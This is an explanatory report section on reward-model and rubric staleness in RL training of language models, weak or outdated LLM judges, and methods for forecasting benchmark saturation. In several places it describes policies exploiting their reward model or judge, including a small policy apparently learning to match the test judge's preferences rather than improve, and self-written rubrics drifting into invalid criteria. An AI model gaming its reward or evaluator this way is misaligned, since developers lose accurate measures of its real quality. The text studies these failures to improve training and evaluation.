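Retraining the reward model every 25,000 or 50,000 samples gave worse results than retraining it every 100,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this was because each time the reward model changed, they had to reset a helper network that predicts the reward. If so, the problem came from the training algorithm, and methods without such a network might work with shorter intervals.

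Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, create new comparisons without anyone judging them. They train the policy, then have the old and new versions answer the same prompts. The reward model learns to prefer the new version's answers, on the assumption that training has improved the policy. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the resulting policy won 54.1% of the time after adjusting for length. A policy trained in three rounds with a frozen reward model won 47.2%, even though it used 50% more training prompts.

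The policy may have learned to exploit the reward model, in which case its new answers are worse and the update trains the reward model to prefer them. To guard against this, Shi and colleagues keep the version of the policy that wins most often against its predecessor, and they discard pairs in which the older answer scores much higher. But both safeguards rely on the existing reward model's judgments, so neither can catch an error that it makes confidently. The main experiment updated the reward model only once, between two policy updates, which gave such errors little time to build up. The researchers warn that continuing the process without limit could lead to overoptimisation.

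Huang and colleagues' method, R2M, updates the reward model at every training step. To limit computation, it trains only the reward model's final scoring layer and a small added component, which takes in the policy's hidden states (the internal numbers the policy computes while writing an answer). For each prompt, the reward model learns to prefer the answer it scored highest to the one it scored lowest, and an extra term encourages a wider spread of scores. The table shows the resulting policies' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, and on summarising forum posts.

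| Reward model used in training | Dialogue (Llama 3, 8B) | Summaries (Pythia, 2.8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer updated on its own scores | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, no updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M: hidden states and updates | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Updating the scoring layer on its own scores helped a little in dialogue but hurt summarisation considerably. Only combining this update with hidden states helped on both tasks. The hidden states seem to carry useful information, because replacing them with random noise in the dialogue task cut the win rate from 34.5% to 25.4%.

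It is less clear that R2M works by keeping up with the policy. After training, the Llama version of the reward model ranked answers more accurately than the frozen one on an ordinary test set (78.6% versus 72.3%). This suggests it had become better at ranking answers in general, which would help even if staleness were not a problem. The dialogue runs were also fairly short, at 51,200 sampled answers.

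### When a reward model marks its own work

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* reports a much worse result from a longer experiment with image generators. After a frozen scorer's agreement with an outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18, the researchers tested whether refreshing the scorer would help. They trained the image model for five rounds of 2,000 steps. Between rounds, they updated the scorer on the image model's latest output, using the scorer's own labels.

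Agreement with the outside panel recovered after each refresh, but by less each time, and it declined again within every round. Its peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five rounds. The panel consisted of three other scoring models, so these figures show a loss of agreement with independent judges, not directly with people.

This is consistent with the gains from Mutual-Taught and R2M, which both gave the reward model information besides its own labels. Mutual-Taught used the order of the two policies, and R2M used the policy's hidden states. They also ran for fewer rounds or on fewer samples. Still, the decline is what one would expect from self-labelling in general. If a scorer confidently gives high marks to a bad image, it will label the image good, and retraining will reinforce the mistake, which only a label from another source can correct.

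A small number of outside labels can make a model improve when training on its own scores alone would make it worse. On GenEval, which checks whether images contain what the prompt asked for, the image model scored 0.495 before training and 0.449 after training on its own scores. When the researchers used the outside panel's scores for one image in sixteen, it reached 0.544. It reached 0.602 when they chose which images to check, adjusted the remaining scores accordingly, and used a more demanding version of the self-score.

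Using the panel for every image gave a GenEval score of only 0.515, although the panel's own scores rose far more than in any other run reported. The image model may have started to exploit the panel's weaknesses, or the scores may have diverged because the panel also rewards visual appeal, which GenEval does not measure. In either case, independence alone does not make a judge a safe training target.

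The researchers fed the outside scores into training but did not retrain the scorer on them, so they did not test a refresh with outside labels. The best evidence for such a refresh is still the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, in which the gold model supplied new labels each round and the gap between it and the reward model narrowed from round to round. Together, the experiments favour using label-free updates to lengthen the time between batches of outside labels, but they don't support dropping those labels altogether.

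### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant gives the best-known schedule. The company updated its reward models and policies about once a week, using new human comparisons. Wolf and colleagues say it was the first to use this repeated approach, which it adopted because its reward models had too little data on high-scoring answers. Anthropic also restarted the policy from the same point every time, which Wolf and colleagues later found to be the most reliable choice in their own experiments.

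For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta collected human comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model. For Llama 3, in 2024, it ran six rounds, each time collecting new comparisons of answers from its latest models.

These schedules are of limited use for planning a refresh now. They are set in weeks or rounds, but a reward model becomes less reliable the further the policy moves, and a lab with ten times the computing power could move its policy just as far in much less time. The experiments don't provide a standard interval either, since their updates range from every step to every 6,000 steps.

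Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published the equivalent schedules for their current models. They also haven't published how far they let a policy move before they update the reward model, or what share of the new labels comes from people. Staff at ByteDance and Alibaba helped write the papers on R2M and Mutual-Taught, but these papers describe research on small open models, not what either company does with its own products.

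### Tests of reward models age too

Developers also use benchmarks to choose between reward models. RewardBench, released in 2024, contains pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, and a reward model's score is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Part of it was soon saturated. On ordinary chat, the 8-billion-parameter reward model that Shi and colleagues started from scored 99.4%, and GPT-4o scored 96.1%. On the harder chat questions, the same reward model scored 65.1%, compared with GPT-4o's 76.1%. Its overall average of 84.7% therefore hid the fact that it had almost no room to improve on ordinary chat but plenty on the harder questions.

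The Allen Institute for AI released a successor, RewardBench 2, in 2025. It uses new prompts, and for most of them the reward model has to pick the best of four answers instead of two. On average, reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Part of that drop comes from the format rather than from harder questions. Suppose a reward model prefers the right answer to any one wrong answer 90% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, it would rank the right answer above all three wrong ones only 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. Real mistakes overlap, so the format's effect is probably smaller than this.

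A reward model that scores well on such a test may not do as well when developers use it to pick the best of many answers or to train a policy, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The survey also reports that many reward models struggle with questions from a new field or of a different difficulty, and with reasoning in an unfamiliar format. Test accuracy is still somewhat informative. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons were about equally hard to exploit, whatever their size.

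No fixed test can show that a frozen reward model has gone stale, because neither the reward model nor the test answers change, so the score stays the same. In the image-generator experiment, the frozen scorer ranked the good image higher 81% of the time on a fixed set of good and bad images throughout training, while its agreement with the outside panel on the model's current images almost disappeared.

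A useful check therefore needs answers from the current policy and a judge other than the reward model. In one such check, Shi and colleagues had their latest policy write several answers to each of 2,000 prompts. Each version of the reward model picked the answer it scored highest, and GPT-4 compared the picks. With each update, the reward model's picks beat the original's more often.

Even then, an average over all answers can hide errors in the highest-scoring answers, which matter most in training. Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of the reward model's scores with the gold model's, not just the averages. At high divergence, the two distributions moved apart in every round, even in rounds where the average scores had come close.

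## How do rubrics and their graders go out of date?

A rubric can become useless for training once the policy has learned to meet all its criteria, even if they are all still correct. The judge that applies the rubric can also become unreliable if the policy's answers get too good for it to grade. Several groups published methods in 2026 for rewriting rubrics during training, but a new rubric does not make a weak judge reliable.

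### From criteria to a training signal

The policy writes a group of answers, or rollouts, to the same prompt, often eight of them. The judge marks each answer on each criterion. A program adds up the points and divides them by the maximum, which usually gives a reward between 0 and 1. The training method then makes answers with a positive advantage over the rest of the group more likely:

advantage = (reward - group average) / group standard deviation

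Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each. If all eight rollouts meet seven of them, those seven add the same amount to every rollout's score and to the average, so they cancel out when the average is subtracted. Only the other three criteria can still separate the rollouts. If all eight rollouts meet all ten criteria, every advantage is zero.

That assumes a perfect judge. Suppose instead that the judge gets 5% of its marks wrong at random, and that half of the rollouts meet each criterion on which they still differ. The table shows how much of the variance in total marks comes from real differences between rollouts and how much comes from judging errors.

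| Criteria that still separate the rollouts | Variance from real differences | Variance from errors | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.03 | 0.48 | 81% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 56% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0% |

The judge can still make mistakes on saturated criteria, so the noise stays the same while the real differences shrink. In the last row, the only differences left come from the judge's mistakes. Dividing by the standard deviation scales these differences up, so the policy changes as much as it would for a group with real differences.

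Real judges are less random than this, and exact ties are common. Chen and colleagues used a judge that gives one score for the whole rubric. In 24.5% of the 32,653 groups they examined, all eight answers got the same reward. In 95.5% of those ties, every answer scored at least 0.8 out of 1, so the rubrics in tied groups were nearly always too easy. The average spread of rewards within a group also fell from 0.073 to 0.064 during the run, even though the method was rewriting its rubrics.

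### Replacing criteria one at a time

RARE, the method that Tian and colleagues tested on video scripts, replaces a criterion once all eight scripts get full marks on it. GPT-5.4 compares the scripts to find differences in quality that the other criteria miss, and writes up to three new criteria. The judge then rescores the same scripts before the policy learns from them. In one case, all eight scripts contained everything the user had asked for. The new criterion was whether the plot made sense, and one script got no points on it because its ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

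To track when criteria saturated, the researchers recorded the first time all eight scripts got full marks on each original criterion. The share of criteria that had saturated at least once rose faster later in training. But a saturated criterion can become useful again. Halfway through training, the policy wrote eight new scripts for each of 939 prompts whose criteria had been replaced. All eight got full marks on the old criteria in only 56% of cases, rising to 66% by the end of training. Eight scripts are too few to show that a criterion is no longer useful, because if a policy meets a criterion 95% of the time, all eight scripts will still pass in about two groups out of three.

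The new criteria separated the previously tied scripts in 78% of 3,336 revisions. Of 846 new criteria that the researchers followed into the second half of training, 24.5% had also saturated by the time the same prompt came up again.

A cleaner test of whether revision helps used one shared rubric for each of three types of video. At the first revision, the researchers split training for each type into two branches, one that kept the old rubric and one that switched to the new one. Both branches started from the same checkpoint and used the same data order. On a 100-point test, the branches with the new rubric scored an average of 0.12 points higher after five steps and 0.79 points higher after 20. They scored higher for all three types at the end, but three pairs of short runs are weak evidence for such a small effect.

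Over full training runs, RARE scored 75.8. Fixed rubrics scored 72.0 when tailored to each prompt and 72.8 when one was used for each video type, so RARE led the better fixed option by 3.0 points. RARE worked best when its new criteria described flaws to avoid, and scored 74.0 when they described qualities to aim for.

Rewriting a rubric does not always help. Tian and colleagues adapted two earlier methods to their task, and both did worse than the corresponding fixed rubrics, by 1.2 and 1.6 points. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from a basic form of rewriting on medical, writing and science questions. A separate model, the same size as the policy and not trained for the job, wrote the new criteria. An 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 53.19 with these evolving rubrics and 52.90 with fixed ones. For a 14-billion-parameter policy, the scores were 59.07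 and 59.05. These differences are well within the variation between repeated runs.

A better rubric writer did raise scores. On HealthBench, a medical test, the smaller policy scored 38.9 with fixed rubrics, 39.5 with rubrics from the untrained writer and 42.3 with rubrics from GPT-4.1.

### Rewriting when the rewards saturate

Training a model to write better rubrics takes computing time away from training the policy, so a lab has to decide when to do it. RACE, a method from Chen and colleagues, uses one 8-billion-parameter model both to answer prompts and to write rubrics. The model trains on answering until the share of groups of answers with high and nearly equal rewards, averaged over recent steps, passes a threshold that starts at 40%. It then trains on writing rubrics, using pairs of answers that the old rubrics barely separated, and returns to answering when its rubrics stop improving.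 The method skips groups whose answers are nearly identical, since a better rubric could do little to separate them.

The periods of answering shortened from an average of 27 steps in the first half of the run to 21 in the second. This suggests that rubrics went out of date faster as the policy improved. But the method also adjusts its thresholds to keep these periods near 25 steps, so their length doesn't depend only on how fast rubrics go out of date.

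After the same amount of policy training, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight tests with checkable answers, compared with 71.3 for a fixed schedule that switched every 50 steps. But rewriting on demand clearly beat the fixed schedule with only one of the three settings Chen and colleagues reported. When they aimed for shorter periods, or for skipping fewer groups, RACE's average fell to 71.4.

### Policies that write their own criteria

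Having a policy write its own rubrics costs less than using a frontier model, and its rubrics can improve as its answers do. But a policy rewarded for writing rubrics that separate answers may separate them by something irrelevant, such as formatting. It needs some other check on whether its criteria are any good.

In mathematics, criteria can be checked against the correct answer. Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, trained a policy to write criteria for its own reasoning, such as avoiding tangents. They kept a criterion only if some attempts met it and others did not, and if meeting it correlated above 0.2 with getting the right answer. This threshold is low. If four of eight attempts are right, an irrelevant criterion that four of the eight meet will pass about a quarter of the time. Still, the average correlation rose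 during training, so the policy was learning to write more relevant criteria.

The gains were small. Compared with rewarding only correct answers, the method raised scores across seven tests by an average of 1.3 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.9 points for a 4-billion-parameter model. Each model did worse on one of the seven tests. The method also requires tasks whose answers a program can check, and those tasks need rubrics least.

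For open-ended medical questions, *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used existing rubrics as the check. It trained a policy and a rubric writer together, updating both at every step. It rewarded the writer for criteria that separated the answers, covered different qualities, resembled a reference rubric and helped the policy improve its answers. A second version removed the reference rubric. The table compares the results for a 4-billion-parameter policy.

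| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Example answers only | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Then fixed reference rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Then evolving rubrics, no reference | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Then evolving rubrics with reference | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |

Without the reference, the policy improved on HealthBench Hard, which resembles its training data, but ended well below the original model on the other two tests. Drifting criteria may have contributed to the losses. The rubric writer had become much better at judging safety, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the emphasis of the medical training data. But most of the loss came from training on example answers, before the policy had trained on any rubric. Training on the fixed reference rubrics then lowered the scores about as much as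 training on the self-written ones. The results support combining evolving criteria with a reference, but they are poor evidence that self-written criteria drift.

Guan and colleagues looked for drift directly. In their method, the policy also writes new criteria, and a frozen copy of the original policy filters out invalid ones. Three annotators with experience with medical rubrics checked the criteria accumulated for 20 prompts after each of four passes through the training data.

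| Pass | Invalid criteria with the filter | Invalid criteria without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 24.2% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 33.1% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 39.1% |

The most common fault in the criteria was a conflict with medical facts. Other criteria demanded a length or style that the user had not asked for. Training without the filter lowered the policy's score on one medical test from 49.3 to 47.8 but raised its HealthBench score from 34.2 to 43.1, so a lab that looked only at HealthBench would have missed the damage. Even with the filter, the share of invalid criteria rose with each pass. The filter agreed with the human annotators only 78.5% of the time.

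### Fixed criteria as an anchor

One response to drift is to keep a fixed set of criteria in the reward permanently. Guan and colleagues add each answer's score on this base rubric to its score on the evolving criteria. When every answer in a group meets the base criteria, the base scores cancel out. If some answers later fail one of those criteria, they lose points relative to the others, and training pushes the policy back toward meeting it.

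The base rubric therefore protects what the policy has already learned, but it can't show whether a new criterion is valid. The run without a filter also had a base rubric, and more than a third of its added criteria still ended up invalid.

Expert-written base rubrics also don't always give a better result. With fixed rubrics alone, expert-written ones gave a HealthBench score of 41.8, compared with 38.9 for rubrics written by the original model. This advantage disappeared when evolving criteria were added, with scores of 44.6 for the expert-written rubrics and 45.1 for the model-written ones.

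RARE discards saturated criteria, which might let the policy forget them. Tian and colleagues checked for this and found that the share of individual scripts that fully met the discarded criteria instead rose, from 86.6% halfway through training to 90.4% at the end. However, those runs lasted at most 132 steps, and a longer run would leave more time for forgetting.

### Who graded the gains?

If the same model writes the criteria or grades the answers in both training and testing, a higher test score may only mean that the policy has learned to match that model's preferences. The table shows how each of the five studies assigned the writing and grading.

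| Study | Wrote the criteria | Graded in training | Graded the final test | Gain over fixed rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7-Plus | GPT-5.4 | 3.0 to 3.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | the policy | Qwen3-1.7B | answer keys and code tests | 1.9 |
| Sheng and colleagues | the policy | a small verifier and an answer key | answer keys | 0.9 and 1.3, over no rubrics |
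| Ding and colleagues | a model sharing the policy's base | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.9 and 3.9 (HealthBench Hard) |
| Guan and colleagues | the policy | GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.4 and 2.1 |

The largest gain, 8.9 points, comes from the study that used the same judge throughout and ran each experiment only once. The studies that used answer keys found the smallest gains. The tasks differed, so the judges may not be the reason, but one would expect this pattern if shared judges inflate results.

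GPT-5.4's double role in the RARE experiment is also a concern. The trained policy, with only 4 billion parameters, scored 75.8 on GPT-5.4's test, well above Claude Sonnet 4.6's 67.4. It had probably learned to write the kind of script that scores well on the test rather than become the better writer overall. But five doctoral students in computer science also preferred RARE's scripts to those from fixed rubrics. They compared 60 pairs blind, and the majority chose RARE's script in 38 pairs and the other in 13.

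The human evidence for EvoRubric is weaker. Annotators compared its answers to 50 medical prompts with those of the policy trained with the separate rubric writer. They preferred EvoRubric's answers 42% of the time and the other policy's 28% of the time. Chance would produce a gap that large about three times in ten. The annotators found EvoRubric's answers more concise and relevant, but more often judged the other policy's answers more complete.

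### Judges weaker than the model they grade

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argue in *JudgeBench*, a test for judges, that as models' answers become more sophisticated, grading them takes stronger judges. On this test, RACE's rubrics scored 35.0 with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge used in its training and 62.2 with GPT-5.4 as the judge. With the training judge, they scored only 2.8 points more than rubrics from the fixed schedule.

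A lab that has trained the best model has no stronger model to use as a judge. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how much a weaker judge can help. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a new model's answers are correct. People label a small random sample, and the judge marks that sample and many more answers. The labelled sample shows how much too high or too low the judge's marks are on average, and the developer corrects the judge's overall score by that amount.

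With the best possible weighting and unlimited marks from the judge, the developer needs only this fraction of the human labels to get the same precision:

1 - ρ²

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. Such a judge can therefore at most halve the number of human labels needed.

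For example, suppose a model and a judge each get 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, and the judge passes the model's answer whenever it matches its own. In the best case, where they never get the same question wrong, the judge catches all 100 of the model's errors but also fails 100 correct answers, so half of its fail marks are wrong. ρ² is then 0.44, and 556 human labels combined with the judge's marks give as precise an estimate as 1,000 human labels alone. If the model and judge share half of their mistakes, ρ² drops to 0.20 and the developer needs about 800 labels. In the researchers' experiments, using a judge rarely reduced the number of labels needed by more than half, and did so only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

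A weak judge used without any human labels can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Two better models get those same 80 right plus some others, for totals of 85 and 95. The judge agrees with the weaker model on 95 questions, including 15 that both get wrong, but with the stronger model on only 85. Real models' mistakes don't overlap so neatly, but the order of ten leading models still changed considerably when Dorner and colleagues graded them using answers from Llama 3 70B, which is right on 79% of MMLU.

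Even a judge that agrees with human labels 85% of the time could hide a true gap of up to 30 points between two models if its errors favour one and count against the other.

A rubric can sometimes avoid this limit by making it easier to mark an answer than to produce one. If a criterion states that the correct area is 144 square units, a judge can check for that number without solving the problem. This may be why such a small judge could help train RACE's much larger policy. But RACE's policy also writes the rubric, so if it gets the problem wrong, it may put the wrong answer in the criterion.

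### How judges cope with newer models

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested whether judges go out of date. They trained judges on answers from older models that solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, then tested them on answers from mostly newer models that solved 42% to 50%. Each test item paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one. All nine combinations of three judges and three training methods did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points.

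Some of that drop may be because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. But the judges' training was also out of date, since training them on the stronger models' answers instead improved all nine results, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On the older models' answers, the updated judges did at most 3.3 points worse than judges trained on those answers, and some did better. All the answers came from models released no later than March 2025, so the experiment doesn't show how much a judge would lose on the latest frontier models.

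Replacing a judge can also make new scores incomparable with old ones. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that absolute scores are likely to shift more than head-to-head comparisons when the judge changes.

Another option is to keep an imperfect judge and correct for its errors, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes. If a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, a model that passes 78% of the time must be correct 80% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78. But someone has to measure those error rates on human-labeled answers, and the rates may differ for the next, stronger model. If a developer measures them again for every new model, the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved still applies.

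## How can the date of saturation be forecast?

People who maintain a benchmark want to know when it will stop distinguishing between the leading models, so they can have a successor ready. Most forecasts extend the S-shaped curve of rising scores to the date when the leading model should pass some threshold, such as 90%. The methods differ mainly in how much evidence they use from outside the benchmark.

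### A straight line through past scores

The simplest forecast uses only the leading scores on the benchmark itself. An S-shaped curve is hard to extend by eye, so forecasters first convert each score p into its logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 - p))

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has 2.20 and 10% has -2.20. If scores follow a logistic (S-shaped) curve, the logit rises by the same amount r every month. The forecaster can then draw a straight line through the logits and read off when scores will reach any given level.

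OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro cited leading scores of 23.3% and 80.3%, eight months apart. The calculation for those two scores is:

- logit of the first score: ln(0.233 / 0.767) = -1.19
- logit of the second score: ln(0.803 / 0.197) = 1.41
- slope: r = (1.41 + 1.19) / 8 = 0.325 a month

Going from 20% to 80% is a rise of 2.77 logits, which at this slope takes 2.77/r, or about 8.5 months. A score of 90% is 0.79 logits above the last score, so its forecast date is about 2.4 months after that score.

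A line always fits two points perfectly, so the fit can't show how wrong the forecast might be. Luck in the choice of the 731 public tasks would typically change the slope by only about 5%. The way testers ran the models matters much more. GPT-5, which scored the 23.3% on a tight budget, got 41.8% under more generous conditions. Starting from 41.8% cuts the slope to 0.217 a month. The rise from 20% to 80% then takes almost 13 months, and 90% comes 3.6 months after the last score.

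The line also rises smoothly, but the leading score jumps whenever a company releases a better model. If the next strong model comes out four months after the last one, the leading score will stay below 90% until then, even if the line crosses 90% sooner.

Even the flattening of scores near the top is an assumption. Ho and colleagues fitted curves to scores from 38 benchmarks and found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted held-out scores about as well as an S-shaped curve. A straight line through the two raw SWE-Bench Pro scores reaches 90% after 1.4 months instead of 2.4.

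### What a lower ceiling does to the line

The ordinary logit assumes that a perfect model would score 100%. If faulty tasks lower the maximum score to c, the forecaster should use the logit of p/c, the fraction of that maximum the model has achieved. The table repeats the SWE-Bench Pro calculation for four values of c.

| Assumed ceiling | Months from the last score to 90% | Months from the last score to 90% of the ceiling |
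|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 95% | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 90% | never | 0.2 |
| 85% | never | already passed, 1.3 months earlier |

A lower ceiling means that models reach 90% later or never, but also that the benchmark is closer to saturation. A team that waits for a score of 90% before replacing a test will never replace it if the ceiling is 90%. The last column is therefore more useful for planning.

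Forecasters have to get a benchmark's ceiling from an audit of its tasks, because early scores can't show what it is. If the leading score goes from 5% to 20%, for example, the rise is 1.56 logits with a ceiling of 100% and 1.58 with a ceiling of 90%, a difference far too small to notice. The two assumptions give clearly different results only when scores approach the top, by which time the forecast is of little use.

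For SWE-Bench Pro, even an audit doesn't settle which ceiling to use. OpenAI's audit implied a ceiling of only 75% to 77%, but the formula is undefined for scores above the ceiling, so a forecaster who accepts that estimate can't include the 80.3% score in the fit.

### From date to ability, and from ability to score

A new benchmark may have only three or four leading scores, which is very little to fit a line to. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to make up for this with data from other tests. They compared forecasts that go straight from a model's release date to its score with forecasts that estimate its general ability first. Writing σ for the logistic function, which turns a logit back into a score, the equations are:

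- one step: score = σ(a × date + b)
- two steps: ability = c × date + d, then score = σ(e × ability + f)

They tried two measures of ability. One was the first principal component of a table of benchmark scores, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. The other was a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. These ratings work like chess ratings. They have no maximum, so they don't saturate, but a rating only shows how a model compares with the others on the site.

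Substituting the ability equation into the score equation gives another logistic curve in the date, so the extra step doesn't change the shape of the forecast. It does allow more data to be used in fitting the curve. The researchers fitted the line from date to ability using only leading models (those that no earlier model had beaten). They fitted the curve from ability to score using all models, assuming that weaker models follow the same curve as stronger ones.

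To test the methods, the researchers took 38 models with results on six benchmarks, sorted them by release date and divided them into four groups. They fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the scores of the next, then added that group to the data and predicted the one after, and so on. The table shows the typical error in the predictions for leading models, on a scale from 0 to 1. This error is a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large misses. The researchers also tried predicting scores from the amount of computing used in training instead of the release date.

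| Route to the score | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through the Arena rating | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through the principal component | 0.082 | 0.105 |

Forecasting from the date through the principal component cut the error by about a third compared with using the date alone. But an extra step did not always help, since forecasting from compute through the Arena rating gave the worst result of all. With so few leading models in each group, the difference between 0.082 and 0.095 could easily be due to chance.

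### How many months is an error of 0.082?

Anyone who has to replace a benchmark cares about errors in the forecast date, and how large a date error a given score error produces depends on how fast scores are rising. On a logistic curve with slope r, a score of p rises by r × p × (1 - p) a month. With the SWE-Bench Pro slope of 0.325, that is 8.1 points a month near 50% and 2.9 points a month near 90%. An error of 8.2 points in the score is equivalent to about one month near 50% and almost three months near 90%.

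Because the curve bends a lot near the top, score errors of the same size there can correspond to different errors in time. If a forecast gives 90% for a certain date, a true score of 81.8% means progress is about two months behind the forecast, while a true score of 98.2% means it is more than five months ahead.

When scores on a benchmark rise more slowly, the same error in score becomes a larger error in months. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the simplest agent set-up they tried would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 and 90% in January 2028, which implies a slope of only 0.085 log-odds a month. At that slope, an error of 8.2 points equals about four months near 50% and eleven near 90%.

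These conversions are rough, because the error of 0.082 comes from six other benchmarks. Some test periods were also as short as two months, and Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about how accurate their forecasts are over longer periods. A lab planning a year ahead should expect larger errors.

### Where the two-step forecast goes wrong

Forecasts of agents' scores are especially sensitive to elicitation, the effort that testers put into tools, prompts and computing time. Pimpale and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their own simple set-up. The best public system using the same model solved 62.2%, so the researchers made two forecasts. When they added results from the best public systems to their own, they expected a score of 90% around March 2026, almost two years earlier than with their simple set-up alone.

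Choosing the best public results doesn't fully solve this problem. Nearly every one comes from a different system, so the fitted line mixes progress in models with progress in the software around them. If developers work hard on that software for a year and then lose interest, the line will rise faster than later scores.

Small samples also make some forecasts too imprecise to plan with. For RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, the researchers had scores for eight leading models. Their 95% interval for when agents would match the human experts' baseline ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

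They also assumed a ceiling of 100% for both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. Their forecast from the best public systems was 87% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026, above the ceiling of about 84% implied by OpenAI's later audit.

It is harder to account for a change in how developers train models. Almost all the models in the data had improved mainly through larger training runs on text. OpenAI had just released o1, its first reasoning model, and the researchers warned that models that reason at length might bring faster progress than they had forecast. No method that extends a past trend can anticipate such a change, though data from more benchmarks can help a forecaster notice it sooner.

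### One scale for models and benchmarks

The joint model that Ho and colleagues built at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time. Its central equation is:

score = σ(α(C - D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (the ability at which a model scores 50%), and α is the benchmark's slope, which is lower when its tasks vary more in difficulty.

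Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but most models shared enough benchmarks with others to link them all. Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through a third that shares benchmarks with each. The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set both using WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning. On this scale, GPT-4.5 has an ability of 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

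Placing a new benchmark on the scale requires scores from at least two models of known ability. Suppose that GPT-4.5 scores 10% on an invented benchmark and GPT-5 scores 40%:

- difference in logits: -0.41 + 2.20 = 1.79
- slope: α = 1.79 / (2.65 - 2.09) = 3.2
- difficulty: D = 2.65 + 0.41 / 3.2 = 2.78
- ability needed for 90%: 2.78 + 2.20 / 3.2 = 3.46

The ability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year in the data (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A score of 90% requires 0.81 units more ability than GPT-5 had. At that rate, the forecast is that a model will reach 90% about 18 months after GPT-5's release.

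To fit a line to the benchmark's own scores, a team would have to wait for several successive top-scoring models. The joint model can use scores from any model with a known ability, including old and weak ones, so a team could make this forecast on the day it finishes the benchmark. The pace of 0.55 units a year is estimated from dozens of benchmarks, so one odd result changes it very little. When the researchers repeatedly dropped some of the benchmarks at random, 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64.

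Forecasts for the hardest new benchmarks are much less reliable, because nearly all the scores are at the flat bottom of the curve. Suppose GPT-4.5 gets 1 out of 100 questions right and GPT-5 gets 3. The same calculation forecasts a score of 90% about five years after GPT-5's release. If GPT-4.5 had got one more question right, the forecast would be 14 years. Ho and colleagues think their estimates of difficulty for the newest benchmarks are probably too high for this reason, which would make forecasts based on them too late.

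### Abilities that one number misses

Treating ability as a single number works well on average. Among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the joint model explained an average of 81% of the variation in results. But the exceptions matter for forecasting. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than expected from its general ability, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

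A benchmark saturates when the models best at its particular tasks reach the ceiling. If one company concentrates on coding, its models may saturate a coding benchmark well before the date forecast from the general trend in ability. Ho and colleagues advise checking for this before using the general trend to forecast a single benchmark, and say it may be better to extend the trend in that benchmark's own scores.

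They also looked for signs that developers tune their models to the benchmarks they report. They estimated each model's ability twice, once from recent benchmarks that a major developer had reported and once from recent benchmarks that none had. Estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or less than three months of progress, and the difference could be due to chance. Deliberate tuning therefore seems a smaller problem for the forecasts than the choice of which pace of progress to assume.

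### The current pace of progress

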